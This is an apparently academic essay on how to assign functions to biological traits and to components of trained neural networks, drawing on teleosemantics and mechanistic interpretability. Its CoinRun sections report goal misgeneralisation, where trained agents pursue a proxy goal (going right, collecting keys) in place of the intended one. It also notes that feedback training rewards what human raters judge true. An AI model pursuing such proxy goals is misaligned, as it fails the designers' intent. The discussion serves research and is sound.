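Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu illustrates a consequence of starting from the user. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state, B, that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and selection favours the mutation for that reason alone. On Millikan's rule, B represents the absence of snorf. Yet a kimu with the mutation would walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag, and it might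 not recognise a snorf standing in front of it. Millikan accepts the result. She argues that a state need not represent what causes it, because otherwise a tortoise could never represent something as food, since being nutritious isn't a visible property.

### The most mechanistic description

Neander's rule applies to chains of effects in which each effect happens by means of the one before it. The rule gives priority to the lowest, most mechanistic effect. Suppose a gene changes the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen in its blood. The new shape increases oxygen uptake, which lets the antelope live on higher ground, where it finds richer summer pasture, stays healthier and has more offspring. Selection favoured the gene for all of these effects, but under Neander's rule the function of the altered haemoglobin is to take up more oxygen.

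Of the frog's three candidates, "small dark moving thing" is the lowest. The trouble is that the rule doesn't stop there, because the frog detects the dark thing by means of light and detects the light by means of its retina. Neander later developed a version for sensory states that picks out more distant causes. On this version, a state R represents C, and not some nearer cause P, if:

1. selection favoured the sensory system for producing R in response to C; and
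2. if selection also favoured it for producing R in response to P, this was because responding to P was a means of responding to C, and not the reverse.

"In response to" means "caused by", so the opening condition excludes nutrition. The frog's visual system has never been sensitive to nutritional value, and selection can't favour a sensitivity that no ancestor had. The condition excludes the missing crow and the missing infection for the same reason. The means-end clause then excludes the light and the retinal image, leaving something small, dark and moving. The same reasoning gives "red" for the kimu. For Dretske's bacteria, it excludes oxygen, which doesn't move the magnets, and arguably favours the earth's magnetic field over the local field, because the magnets responded to the earth's field by responding to the local field.

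Many people find it odd that a frog snapping at a pellet has made no mistake. Neander replies that the frog's visual system is working properly, and that her theory still allows for error. A frog with a damaged thalamus, a brain region that relays sensory signals, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs, and in those cases R does misrepresent. This is a good answer for someone studying frog vision, but it is less satisfying for someone who wants to explain why a frog surrounded by pellets goes hungry.

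The means-end clause sets no stopping point at the far end of the chain. A fly's wingbeats keep it moving, so the frog responds to the wingbeats by means of responding to the movement. The same reasoning that took us from the retina to the fly should then take us from the fly's movement to its wingbeats, and so on. Bergman lists three philosophers who argue that Neander's solution fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content* adds that Garson thinks Neander should borrow Dretske's strategy here, which would bring back Loewer's objection.

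### Price and Rowlands

Carolyn Price took the position most directly opposed to Enç's. In *Determinate functions* (1998) and a later book, she argued that each trait has a unique correct function and proposed several principles for finding it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Enç agrees with her in his chapter that teleological theories of content need determinate functions, but raises problems for her attempt to show that functions are determinate enough.

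One of Price's principles is an abstractness condition. In *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, Artiga (2011) thinks that Price tacitly relies on a popular argument about what selection favours when she spells out this condition, even though she rejects that argument. The argument comes from Elliott Sober's example of a toy that sorts balls by size. All the small balls happen to be red, so only red balls reach the bottom. The toy has selected red balls, but it has selected them *for* being small. We can tell because a small blue ball would also have fallen through, and a large red one would not.

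The test seems to favour flies when applied to the frog. Frogs would not have evolved to catch dark specks if the specks had not been flies, and they would have evolved to catch red triangles if flies had looked like red triangles. But the test can be repeated, since frogs would have evolved to detect whatever was food if flies had not been. Richard Goode and Paul Griffiths pointed out in 1995 that repeating the test leads eventually to "fitness-enhancing thing", and Artiga adds that it would do so for every representation in every animal. Price's own answer for the frog, something like "nutritious fly", avoids this, but stopping there requires some other principle.

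Goode and Griffiths blamed the mistake on comparing properties at different levels, like asking whether a machine selects balls for being red or for being coloured. Artiga replies that a red ball can't fail to be coloured, but a fly can fail to be food, so the comparison at least makes sense in the frog's case. He rejects the argument anyway, because Sober's distinction doesn't support its counterfactuals. With the toy, we change only the ball, whereas with the frog, we change the world and imagine that a different frog evolves. It is hard to see why the imaginary frog's detector should determine the function of the real frog's detector.

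Mark Rowlands argued in *Teleological Semantics* (1997) that the organism and the mechanism have different functions. The mechanism in the frog has what he calls an algorithmic function, which is to respond to small dark moving things. The frog as a whole has an organismic function, which is to detect something it can eat. When a pellet goes by, the mechanism correctly registers a small dark moving thing, but the frog mistakes it for food.

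That is close to what most people would say about the pellet, and it removes the apparent conflict by assigning the two functions to different things. But a version of the original question remains at each level. The mechanism might respond to the speck or to the light from it, and the frog might detect flies, food or uninfected food. Rowlands could add Neander's clause for the mechanism and Millikan's rule for the frog, but the objections to both would then apply.

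### The mouse that misses a silent hawk

A rule can also fail because the descriptions don't form a chain, as in Winning's example of mice. Selection tuned their hearing to a frequency band, B, in which the local hawks were loud, and one mouse fails to hear a mutant hawk that is almost silent in that band. Winning lists five descriptions of what the mouse's hearing was selected to do. He gives verdicts for four of them, and the verdict for the fifth, "noisy hawks", follows by the same reasoning.

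| Selection favoured the hearing for... | Has it malfunctioned? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| detecting predators that are noisy in band B | No | This predator is almost silent there |
| detecting noisy hawks | No | This hawk isn't noisy |
| detecting hawks | Yes | A hawk came and the mouse missed it |
| detecting predators | Yes | A predator came and the mouse missed it |
| detecting sounds in general | No | The mouse can still hear other sounds |

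All five descriptions fit the evolutionary history. Whenever hearing saved an ancestral mouse, the mouse heard a sound, and the sound came from a noisy predator that was also a hawk. Neander's rule doesn't choose among the descriptions, because they differ only in breadth. The antelope reaches higher ground by taking up more oxygen, but the hawk and the predator are the same animal, so none of the five descriptions is the lowest step.

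Neander could answer that Winning's list omits the description her rule would favour, "responding to sound in band B". Mice detect noisy hawks by responding to such sound, so there is a chain after all, and on this description the mouse's hearing is fine. But the problem of breadth recurs within this description, because the function might be to respond to any sound in band B or only to sound above a certain loudness. A mouse that has gone deaf to faint sounds malfunctions on the first version but not on the second. Facts about which sounds ancestral ears responded to would rule out some versions, but probably not all, since those ears presumably differed.

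Millikan can reasonably dispute the word "malfunction". On her account, we judge a part by how it would work in the conditions in which its ancestors succeeded. A drowning man's lungs aren't defective, and an ear that misses a hawk isn't necessarily defective if no ancestral ear would have heard it. This removes the disagreement about whether the ear is broken, but whether it failed at its task on this occasion still depends on how we describe its function.

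Winning's own solution doesn't use selection history. In his imagined automated factory, some robots do the work while others patrol and send any worker that performs badly for repair or scrap. A worker's proper function is whatever these inspectors enforce. Because they react to some differences in performance and ignore others, they set a standard at a definite level of generality, however an outside observer might describe it.

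Cells have inspectors of this sort. Many of the proteins that a cell exports must first fold correctly in a compartment called the endoplasmic reticulum, where sensor proteins react if too many unfolded ones build up. The cell then makes more of the molecules that help proteins fold, slows protein production, stops dividing or, if the problem is severe enough, destroys itself. No single inspector checks a whole heart or ear, but Winning holds that the many small standards add up to a large one, so that the function of the mouse's hearing is whatever all this correction collectively enforces.

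The proposal is attractive because it gives a part a standard it can fail to meet, which Cummins's account doesn't, and because it applies immediately to an organism that came into being by accident. But Winning concedes that nobody can yet trace in detail how thousands of proteins sustain an organ such as the heart. There is also reason to doubt that a larger part always works properly when the smaller parts within it meet their standards. For example, every cell in a heart valve might meet its standard while the valve leaks because it has been misshapen from birth.

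Corrective responses can also be mistaken. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin. If correction sets the standard, those cells seem to have been malfunctioning, when in fact the immune system was. Winning could reply that the body's other responses enforce the opposite standard and that the overall pattern decides which standard applies. He would then need a way to weigh conflicting responses, which could easily reintroduce an outside observer's judgement.

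Winning accepts a further limit. He thinks the frog has a definite category of its own, but allows that there may be no fact about whether to translate it into English as "food", "flies" or "small dark moving things". Similarly, the mouse's hearing has a definite standard that may match none of the five descriptions. This may be enough for a theory of what functions are, but anyone who has to write down what the detector is for still has to choose the words.

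### Accepting more than one answer

Perhaps it was a mistake to demand a single function. Goode and Griffiths concluded that the indeterminacy is "a genuine indeterminacy but a harmless one", because each description belongs to a different branch of biology. A population geneticist can say that the frog detects things that enhance its fitness, an ecologist that it detects flies, and a neuroanatomist that it detects moving black dots, and none of them has to give up their description.

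Selection history may also give more than one answer because selection depends on circumstances. In work from 1996 that Winning quotes, Denis Walsh makes natural selection relative to a "selective regime", meaning all the factors in a trait's environment that might affect its bearers' fitness. The question of what a trait is for is then incomplete until someone specifies the regime. People still have to choose how broadly to describe the regime, but they must state their choice.

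Artiga objects that if the content of the frog's state depends on what scientists want to explain, a theory of content can't use that content to explain minds in purely natural terms. This is a serious problem for teleosemantics, but it matters much less to a physiologist who attributes a function to the frog's detector without trying to explain how thought is possible.

Bergman accepts indeterminacy without making it depend on anybody's interests. He argued in 2021 that the best explanation for the pattern of disagreement about R is that R really has several contents. Nobody thinks that R represents airgun pellets or distant helicopters, but philosophers disagree about whether it represents flies, food or specks, and they have no neutral way to settle the matter. He compared this indeterminacy with that of the word "bald", which has no exact boundary but clearly doesn't apply to a man with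 a full head of hair.

Three years later, Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, made the view more precise. He defines a state's "indeterminacy profile" as the set of all contents whose conditions the state meets, then tests whether a profile can fill the role expected of a single content. "Insect" better explains the tongue's movement, while R indicates specks more reliably, so the whole profile is more informative than either content alone. Correctness then comes in degrees and can hold in some respects but not others. For example, when a pellet goes by, R resembles its successful ancestors in one way but not in another.

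He also withdrew most of the comparison with vagueness. Even the set of acceptable ways to make "tall" precise seems to have no sharp boundary, but a profile is a sharply defined set, because a state either meets the condition for a given content or doesn't. The case for accepting indeterminacy can therefore no longer rely on that comparison.

One objection is that scientists do attribute single contents. Bergman borrows a reply from Frances Egan, who regards such attributions as practical tools with which a scientist names the one content that suits what she is trying to explain, as shorthand for the whole profile. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* objects that it would be outlandish to say that certain neurons in a dragonfly represent a black, non-poisoned, nutritious, fitness-enhancing mosquito. But that is one long content, whereas Bergman attributes several short ones. On his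 view, responding to a pellet is an error only in some respects, while the long content would make it simply an error. His basic theory also lets the image on the frog's retina into the profile, which is a more awkward problem that he leaves unsolved.

Bergman and Enç therefore hold similar views on simple detectors, but they differ about beliefs. Bergman argues that a belief can arise from many sensory cues, so no single cue is its content, and that it can contribute to many actions, so the conditions for any one action's success aren't its content either. That leaves the condition that helps whatever use the person makes of the belief, which is that the belief is true.

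Brian Keeley is less willing to accept indeterminacy even in sensory systems. In *Fixing Content and Function in Neurobiological Systems* (1999), he argues from the discovery of electroreception, the ability of sharks, rays and many other animals to sense electric fields. Physiologists had found that the jelly-filled pores around a shark's head respond to temperature and pressure as well as to weak electric currents, so the function of these organs was in doubt. Scientists reached a consensus by combining studies of behaviour, nerves and evolution, none of which would have been enough alone.

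In experiments published in 1971, Adrianus Kalmijn showed that sharks could find a flatfish hidden under sand in a chamber of agar, a jelly that lets electric fields through. They failed when he covered the agar with a thin plastic film that blocked the field. When he buried a pair of electrodes that imitated the fish's field, the sharks attacked them.

Keeley concludes that claims about function are uncertain in the way that other scientific claims are, and that we have no good reason to add a special problem of indeterminacy. His case shows that a question can look hopeless and turn out to be only underdetermined. But the scientists were choosing between temperature, pressure and electricity, which experiments can separate, and didn't have to choose between "electric fields" and "prey". A shark that bites an electrode has succeeded if the organ's function is to detect electric fields and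 failed if its function is to detect prey, just as with the frog and its pellet. Biologists can agree on everything that happened in Kalmijn's tank without settling which function the organ has.

### What the rules would need in a network

Nobody devised these rules for trained networks, and most of them assume that some kind of selection gave the part its function. Even if training counts as selection, each rule needs something more.

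Dretske's rule applies only to a component that keeps acquiring new cues for the same thing. A network's weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so its components acquire no new cues. Researchers could instead follow a component through training and record whether it came to respond to French recipes, then French poems, then French slang. But training also ends, which leaves a finished list of cues and so the problem Loewer raised.

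To apply Millikan's rule, researchers would have to identify the component's users. In a transformer, many later heads and neurons can use the same output, perhaps for different purposes. The researchers would need to determine what training favoured each user for doing, and then what the output corresponded to in the training texts where using it lowered the loss. Neander's rule requires evidence about which inputs cause the component's activity. This evidence is easier to get from a network than from a frog, because researchers can change an input and run the model again. The two rules can therefore support different labels for one feature, just as they do for the kimu's brain state.

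The means-end clause is harder to apply. The causes of a token in a language model's input include the writer and whatever the writer was describing, so someone using the clause would have to decide whether a component can respond to rain or only to the word "rain".

With trained networks, researchers can test the counterfactual argument that Artiga finds in Price's work by experiment. Biologists can only imagine frogs evolving among flies that look like red triangles, but researchers can retrain a small network on data in which two properties no longer coincide. They would learn what the new network detects, but would still need a reason to think that this settles the function of a component in the old one. To apply Rowlands's distinction to a network, something must take the place of the organism, such as the whole model or the product built around it, and that larger system must have its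 own function.

Winning's account requires parts that detect a component's failures and respond to them in a fixed, all-or-nothing way. Gradient descent corrects weights, but by graded adjustments. Winning excludes simple negative feedback because how far a value must drift to count as a malfunction is a matter of interpretation, and this reason seems to exclude gradient descent too. After training, the correction would have to come from elsewhere in the network. Redundant heads aren't enough, because a head that was already doing the same job hasn't corrected anything.

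Accepting several functions requires the least of the researcher, who has to list the candidates that fit the evidence and state what she wants to explain. But if she then calls one of the component's responses an error, she has to say which function the component failed to perform.

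## Choosing a sense of function for a trained component

Suppose an engineer compresses a language model by rounding its weights, and afterwards one of its induction heads can no longer find the earlier occurrence of a word. On Cummins's account, the head has lost its function. But if training shaped the head to continue patterns and this gave it a selected-effect function, the head still has that function and is failing to perform it. Anyone describing a component therefore has to decide whether to report what it contributes now or what training shaped it to do.

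A causal-role description can include a component's harmful effects. Researchers can say that the rounded head adds noise and that the model would do better without it. But, as with the heart, they can't say that the *head* has failed at its job without adding a standard. A selected-effect function provides that standard and also lets researchers distinguish the head's failures from the model's. When a pattern in the text breaks off and an intact induction head pushes the model towards the wrong word, the model makes a mistake, but the head has done what training shaped it to do.

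A component's selected-effect function depends on its history, so two identical components can differ in function. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière describe an untrained model that happens, by chance, to start with exactly the same weights as a fully trained one. Any ablation or patch would give the same result in both models, so their parts have the same causal roles. Yet on the historical view, the parts of the untrained model have no functions. Experiments on finished weights alone therefore can't establish a selected-effect function. Researchers also need evidence about training, such as the training data or weights saved during training.

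Paul Davies (2014), in *Functions*, a review of a collection edited by Philippe Huneman, summarises arguments from his earlier book that the historical, selected-effect theory cannot justify talk of malfunction either. He also thinks the theory is redundant, because we can analyse history in Cummins's way, by identifying the traits that contribute to a population's capacity to evolve. Similarly, early versions of the head contributed to the training run's capacity to lower the loss. Someone persuaded by Davies can still report that training shaped the head to continue patterns and that it no longer does so. Calling this a malfunction would add only that people expected otherwise. An engineer could accept that, but anyone who uses functions to explain misrepresentation needs malfunction to be more than a failed expectation.

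### Whether training is a kind of selection

Training changes weights according to their effects on the loss, so a trained network's parts exist partly because of what they do. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) concludes that stochastic gradient descent performs cumulative selection on a network's parameters. A biologist can treat the negative of the loss as fitness.

There are two obvious objections to treating gradient descent as a form of selection. Natural selection works on variation that arises without regard to what would be useful, but the gradient indicates which way each weight should move. Gradient descent also adjusts a single set of weights instead of favouring some reproducing individuals over others, as natural selection does. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* answers the first objection by saying that including biased search "seems to do little harm". That may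 be right, but it doesn't answer the second objection.

The rivals in selection might be weight patterns inside the network. According to *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025), a large network starts with many random weight patterns, and gradient descent strengthens those that help reduce error and weakens the others. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) makes the same comparison but calls the process "highly directed". However, these patterns don't reproduce, and on the traditional selected-effect account only things that are copied can acquire functions.

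Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, drops that requirement. On his definition, a trait's function is whatever it did that made it leave more copies than its rivals in the same population, or outlast them. His clearest example is the connection between nerve and muscle in newborn rats. At birth, several motor neurons connect to each muscle fibre, and within two weeks competition leaves only one. The surviving connection didn't reproduce, but it outlasted the others because of something it did, and Garson takes that to be its function. He argues that philosophers accept natural selection as a source of functions because it explains why a trait is there, distinguishes functions from lucky accidents and allows a trait to fail, and that retention through competition does all three too.

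The definition would be far too broad if it didn't require a population. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but hardness isn't their function. Garson argues that this is because one rock's survival makes no difference to another's. Ten rocks grinding against their neighbours in a pile do affect each other, but only 18 of the 45 possible pairs are in contact, so the pile is at best slightly like a population. Garson also excludes Hebb's rule, by which a connection grows stronger when one neuron frequently activates another. He says that without competition, this can amplify existing functions but not create new ones.

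So it matters whether the parts of a network compete or training just adjusts each of them separately. A very small network helps here. Suppose it predicts a number $y$ from two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and each input passes through its own path of two weights that start out equal and positive. The strength $p_i$ of a path is the product of its two weights, and the prediction is $\hat{y} = p_1 x_1 + p_2 x_2$. If the loss is half the average squared error and the steps are very small, gradient descent changes each strength at the rate

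$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = 2\,p_i \, \mathbb{E}\big[x_i\,(y - \hat{y})\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the training data. A path grows in proportion to its present strength, as a population does, and its growth rate depends on how well its input predicts the error that *remains*. Both paths draw on the same error, so each one's growth slows the other's.

Now suppose that $x_1$, $x_2$ and $y$ are equal in every training example, and that the paths start with strengths of 0.03 and 0.01. Both grow at the same proportional rate, so their ratio stays at three to one, and growth stops when the strengths add up to one, at 0.75 and 0.25. Either path alone would have reached a strength of one. The paths compete for a fixed total, rather like the neurons competing for a muscle fibre.

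This looks like enough interaction for Garson's purposes, but the resemblance is imperfect because the weaker path survives, and the stronger path is stronger because it started that way, not because it performed better. In a large network, components that are active on different inputs may also hardly affect each other's training. Garson similarly says that in brains the relevant population is the group of connections competing for one target, not the whole brain.

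A selected-effect function requires effects that actually occurred, but the gradient may raise a weight from exactly zero, where it contributes nothing to the output, because of what it *would* contribute. This matters less once the weight is in use, because later steps would tend to push it back if it drifted and the loss rose. It is therefore safer to claim that training *maintained* a component because of its effects than that training created it because of them.

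Millikan's account offers a way to avoid the question of whether anything inside the network competes. As Garson explains, she can say that the brain's capacity to rearrange its connections has the inherited function of adapting the animal to its circumstances, and that the arrangements it produces have a "derived" function of doing the same. Engineers likewise keep reusing gradient descent because it lowers the loss, so its products could also have derived functions. *The Vector Grounding Problem* mentions a simpler option, which is that on some prominent theories learning can confer functions without selection.

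Garson offers his theory as an account of biological functions and doesn't mind if it fails to cover artefacts, so applying it to networks extends it. This seems reasonable where a component's effect on the loss explains why the component kept its form. Being part of a trained network doesn't guarantee this, since some patterns may be left over from the random starting weights and others may be side effects of changes that helped elsewhere.

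### Several stages, several jobs

Most chatbots go through more than one kind of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. One common form of later training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank the model's answers, a second network learns to predict their rankings, and the model then learns to produce answers that the second network scores highly.

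In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a model's internal states can be about the world and not just about text. They require that a state carry information about something in the world and that it have been selected for carrying that information. Pre-training gives the model the immediate function of predicting tokens, and a wrong prediction is only a mistake about text. But when the model is later trained on rankings by people told to value truthfulness, success depends on how things really are. They conclude that this later training gives the model the function of producing factually correct statements, so that a false one counts as a failure. In a blog post of the same title, written after the paper was published in 2026, they apply the point to internal states, which persist through this training because they carry information that helps the model answer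 correctly.

This argument has a gap, because the rankings reward what people *judge* to be true. When the judges were right, a component that promoted true answers also promoted approved ones, so the training history fits both descriptions. But the judges were sometimes wrong, and then training rewarded the answers they approved. Anyone who says that a component's function is to promote truth has to explain why those cases don't count, perhaps by treating them as noise in a process that usually rewarded truth.

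On their view, pre-training alone may sometimes be enough. A model that learns only from records of board games can develop internal states that track the position on the board, because tracking it helps the model predict the next legal move. They suggest more tentatively that a prompt containing worked examples can give a model a temporary function without changing any weights.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) also uses training history to determine what counts as success, and includes fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model. But pre-training and fine-tuning can reward different outputs. For example, a component might make "ten per cent" more likely after "humans use only" because this lowered the loss on pre-training texts, which often repeated the myth about our brains. People ranking answers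 during fine-tuning might later mark the myth down, but the component could remain. If it then helps produce the myth in reply to a factual question, it does what pre-training shaped it to do but works against what fine-tuning rewarded.

Biology has conflicts of this kind too. If experimenters cover one of a kitten's eyes from birth, most neurons in its visual cortex come to respond only to the other eye, and they stay that way after the cover comes off. Garson notes that something can look dysfunctional from the standpoint of natural selection yet be functional from that of learning. For a network, it is sensible to name the training stage, as in "pre-training shaped this component to complete familiar phrases".

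The last stage of training doesn't necessarily give a new function to everything it leaves in place. If engineers froze a component's weights during fine-tuning, the component would have survived regardless of its effects. If the weights were free to change and the component's effects on the new reward kept them where they were, there is a better case that fine-tuning gave it a function. Other components may also have learned to use a frozen component's output in a new way, which changes its causal role but not why it is there.

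### The coin at the right end of the level

One experiment on a game-playing network reproduces Dretske's problem with the bacteria almost exactly. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained on CoinRun, a simple video game. The character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only thing worth any. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall, and touching it ended the episode. The agents trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps.

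The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it usually ignored the coin and kept going to the right-hand end. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but appears to use them for a different goal.

An agent that ignores coins will still bump into some of them, so the results need a comparison. Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would hit an invisible coin, and found that their agent hit visible coins somewhat more often. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference of 3.63 percentage points may only reflect the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since it didn't seek out the coin and kept moving right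 past it.

The agent might have been heading for the end wall, rather than seeking the coin or going right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time.

They also examined two parts of the network separately. The *actor* chooses the moves, while the *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come, which guides the actor's training. Across 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. In the levels with a permeable wall, its estimate peaked when the character was just to the left of the wall. The actor nevertheless moved the character past the wall, although the two parts had trained together on the same levels.

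These tests go a long way towards settling what the parts do now. A formula that Langosco and colleagues use shows why the training levels could not settle it. If $\tau$ is a record of the agent's behaviour and $R$ a possible goal, then

$$P(R \mid \tau) \propto P(\tau \mid R)\,P(R)$$

In the training levels, an agent seeking the coin and an agent going right would behave alike. $P(\tau \mid R)$ is therefore the same for both goals, and watching the agent play there doesn't change their relative probabilities. In the test levels, where the coin has been moved, the two goals lead to different behavior. The agent's present goal was only underdetermined by its behavior in training, and moving the coin largely settled which goal it had.

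Moving the coin doesn't settle what training shaped the actor to do. In every rewarded episode the agent reached the coin by going right, just as Dretske's bacteria reached water with little oxygen by following the local magnetic field. A test level separates going right from reaching the coin, as a bar magnet separates following the field from reaching that water. When the agent runs past the coin, its actor has failed if its function is to get coins and succeeded if its function is to go right, and a complete record of training fits both functions.

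The rules for choosing between such descriptions disagree here too. Millikan's rule favours the coin, because going right earned reward only when a coin was there. Neander's favours the rightward movement, or whatever on the screen prompted it, because the agent showed little sign of responding to the coin. Huneman, as Davies reports, holds that selection sometimes cannot decide between descriptions like these, and that we can solve this only by attributing causal-role functions first. Here that would mean using the test levels to find out what the actor does and then saying that training favoured it for doing that. This gives a definite answer, but it implies that running past the coin is not a failure.

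Unlike the bacterium, the agent has designers, who wanted it to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so. Langosco and colleagues rely on this when they call its behaviour misgeneralisation, since their definition requires a low score on the intended reward. That is a good standard for judging the agent, but it comes from the designers' intentions and doesn't show that the training history itself favoured one description of the actor's function.

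Two of their other experiments have the same structure. In one, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of the 102 trials where the red line was not in the way. The agent was choosing between two properties of the original object, color and shape, as with the fly that is both dark and edible. In the other experiment, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. It was trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. When it then met levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for. Keys had been a means to the reward, so this is a chain of the kind Neander's rule addresses.

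### What more varied training settles

If the problem is that the coin was always at the right end of the level, the obvious remedy is to sometimes put it elsewhere during training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original result, then spread the training coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level. The agent trained this way learned to get coins anywhere in the level, including places where it had never seen one.

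The two-path network shows how a few exceptions can have this effect. Let $x_1$ stand for the coin and $x_2$ for the right end, with strengths of 0.75 and 0.25 after the original training. When the coin appears away from the right end, the correct prediction is one but the network predicts 0.75, so the coin path grows. When the right end appears without a coin, the correct prediction is zero but the network predicts 0.25, so the right-end path shrinks. With enough such examples, the strengths approach one and zero. The training history now gives a reason to choose the coin over the right end, because relying on the right end sometimes caused prediction errors.

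The amount of variety needed depends on the task. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze, and varied the cheese's position within a region in the upper right corner. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

It also depends on what the training method optimises. Suppose only one level in 1,000 separates the coin from the right end, and an agent that always goes right gets no reward there. Its average reward is still 99.9% of the maximum, so training that only approximately maximises the average could easily produce such an agent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares maximising the average with minimising the largest expected regret, where regret is the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward the agent gets. Minimising the largest expected regret rules out the agent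 that always goes right, because its regret on the rare level is the whole reward. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises the average but not when it approximately minimises the largest expected regret. In its experiments on small grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary randomisation, although they didn't always find the policies described by the theory.

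As with any retrained network, the new actor's behaviour doesn't settle what the old actor's function was. The new training history also fits several descriptions equally well. If touching the coin still ends every episode, training has rewarded the agent equally for reaching the coin and for completing the level. Another round of training could separate those two by letting the game continue after the agent takes the coin, but the coin would still have a particular colour and shape, and the agent might be seeking any object that looked like it. Each round can rule out the alternatives that someone has thought to separate. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in their blog post that some alternatives may not occur to us, since a network may track features that matter for prediction or reward but don't match the categories people use.

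## Fixing the task, the inputs and the surrounding system

We can describe what a component contributes now even if we can't settle what training shaped it to do. On the causal-role account, this contribution is always to some capacity of a larger system. We rarely name the capacity when we talk about organs. Cummins points out that "The heart functions as a pump" sounds true without qualification because we all assume that circulation is what needs explaining. Stirring, by contrast, has different functions in different recipes and even at different points in the same recipe. An attention head is more like stirring because a language model has many capacities, and nobody can tell which one a researcher means unless she names it.

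### Whether anything can have any function

If every contribution to every capacity counts as a function, almost anything can have almost any function. *A Plea for the Plurality of Function* (Cheng 2016) collects examples that critics have used against Cummins. Mist would have the function of making rainbows, rocks in a river would have the function of widening its delta, and cancer-causing genes would have the function of killing people. By the same reasoning, an attention head would have the function of heating the data centre, since its calculations use electricity.

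Cummins's requirement of explanatory interest rules out heat as a function. Every part of the computer gives off some heat and the total is just the sum, so the way the parts are organised explains almost nothing. The cancer genes are harder to exclude. A biologist could explain how a tumour kills by showing how many genes with simpler effects work together, and this analysis would meet Cummins's criteria well. Cheng replies that Cummins was offering a useful concept to sciences such as anatomy, not trying to capture everyday talk of purposes. He suggests replacing "the function" with "one salient effect". Calling killing people a salient effect of these genes no longer sounds odd, but the new phrase also drops any suggestion that the genes are *for* killing.

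Carl Craver accepts that functions depend on a perspective. In *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy* (2001), he combined Cummins's account with work on mechanisms, so that a part's function is its place in an organised set of activities that produces some phenomenon. The function therefore depends on which phenomenon someone picks. Lee and Dewhurst note that many standard definitions allow only mechanisms for producing something, never mechanisms "as such". Craver also wanted the levels of a mechanism, such as cells within organs, to be real regardless of perspective. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* argues that these two views are incompatible, because we use functions to decide what belongs to a mechanism, so if functions depend on a perspective, the levels do too.

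Many philosophers reject the idea that functions depend on our interests. Winning quotes John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter, who argued in 1987 that biological structures would have had their functions even if we had never existed. They added that some effects interest us but aren't functions, and that some functions don't interest us.

A defender of Craver can reply that our interests determine which question we ask, while facts about the system determine the answer. We chose sea level as the baseline for measuring mountains, but a mountain's height above it doesn't depend on us. Similarly, dinosaurs' hearts contributed to their circulation long before anybody wanted to explain it. The reply also answers the other two complaints. Doctors use heart sounds for diagnosis, but this doesn't make the sounds contribute to circulation. And a part can contribute to a capacity that nobody has thought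 to investigate.

This seems right about contributions, but it leaves open which capacity matters. Winning poses a dilemma. If explanatory interest is just a state of the investigator's mind, the theory relies on her intuitions to pick the capacity. If there is an objective criterion, someone has to state it at the right level of generality. Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, for example, count only contributions to a system's maintenance of itself, but they concede that self-maintenance can be described more or less broadly. The dilemma is serious for a theory meant to give each part one proper function. A researcher describing a network can avoid it by naming the capacity, but she then has no standard by which the component could count as malfunctioning.

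### Choosing between Mary and John

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) specified a capacity of GPT-2 small and looked for the heads that contribute to it. The task, which they called indirect object identification, is to continue an opening like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They measured success by the *logit difference*, which is the right name's score minus the wrong name's, before the model converts scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56, and a gap of this size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

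The task has a simple solution, which is to find all the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues sorted the heads by what they contribute to this solution:

| Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the position after it |
| Duplicate token heads | Attend from the second "John" to the first, and signal that the name is a repeat |
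| Induction heads | Send the same signal by attending to the position after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
| Backup name mover heads | Raise the score of "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

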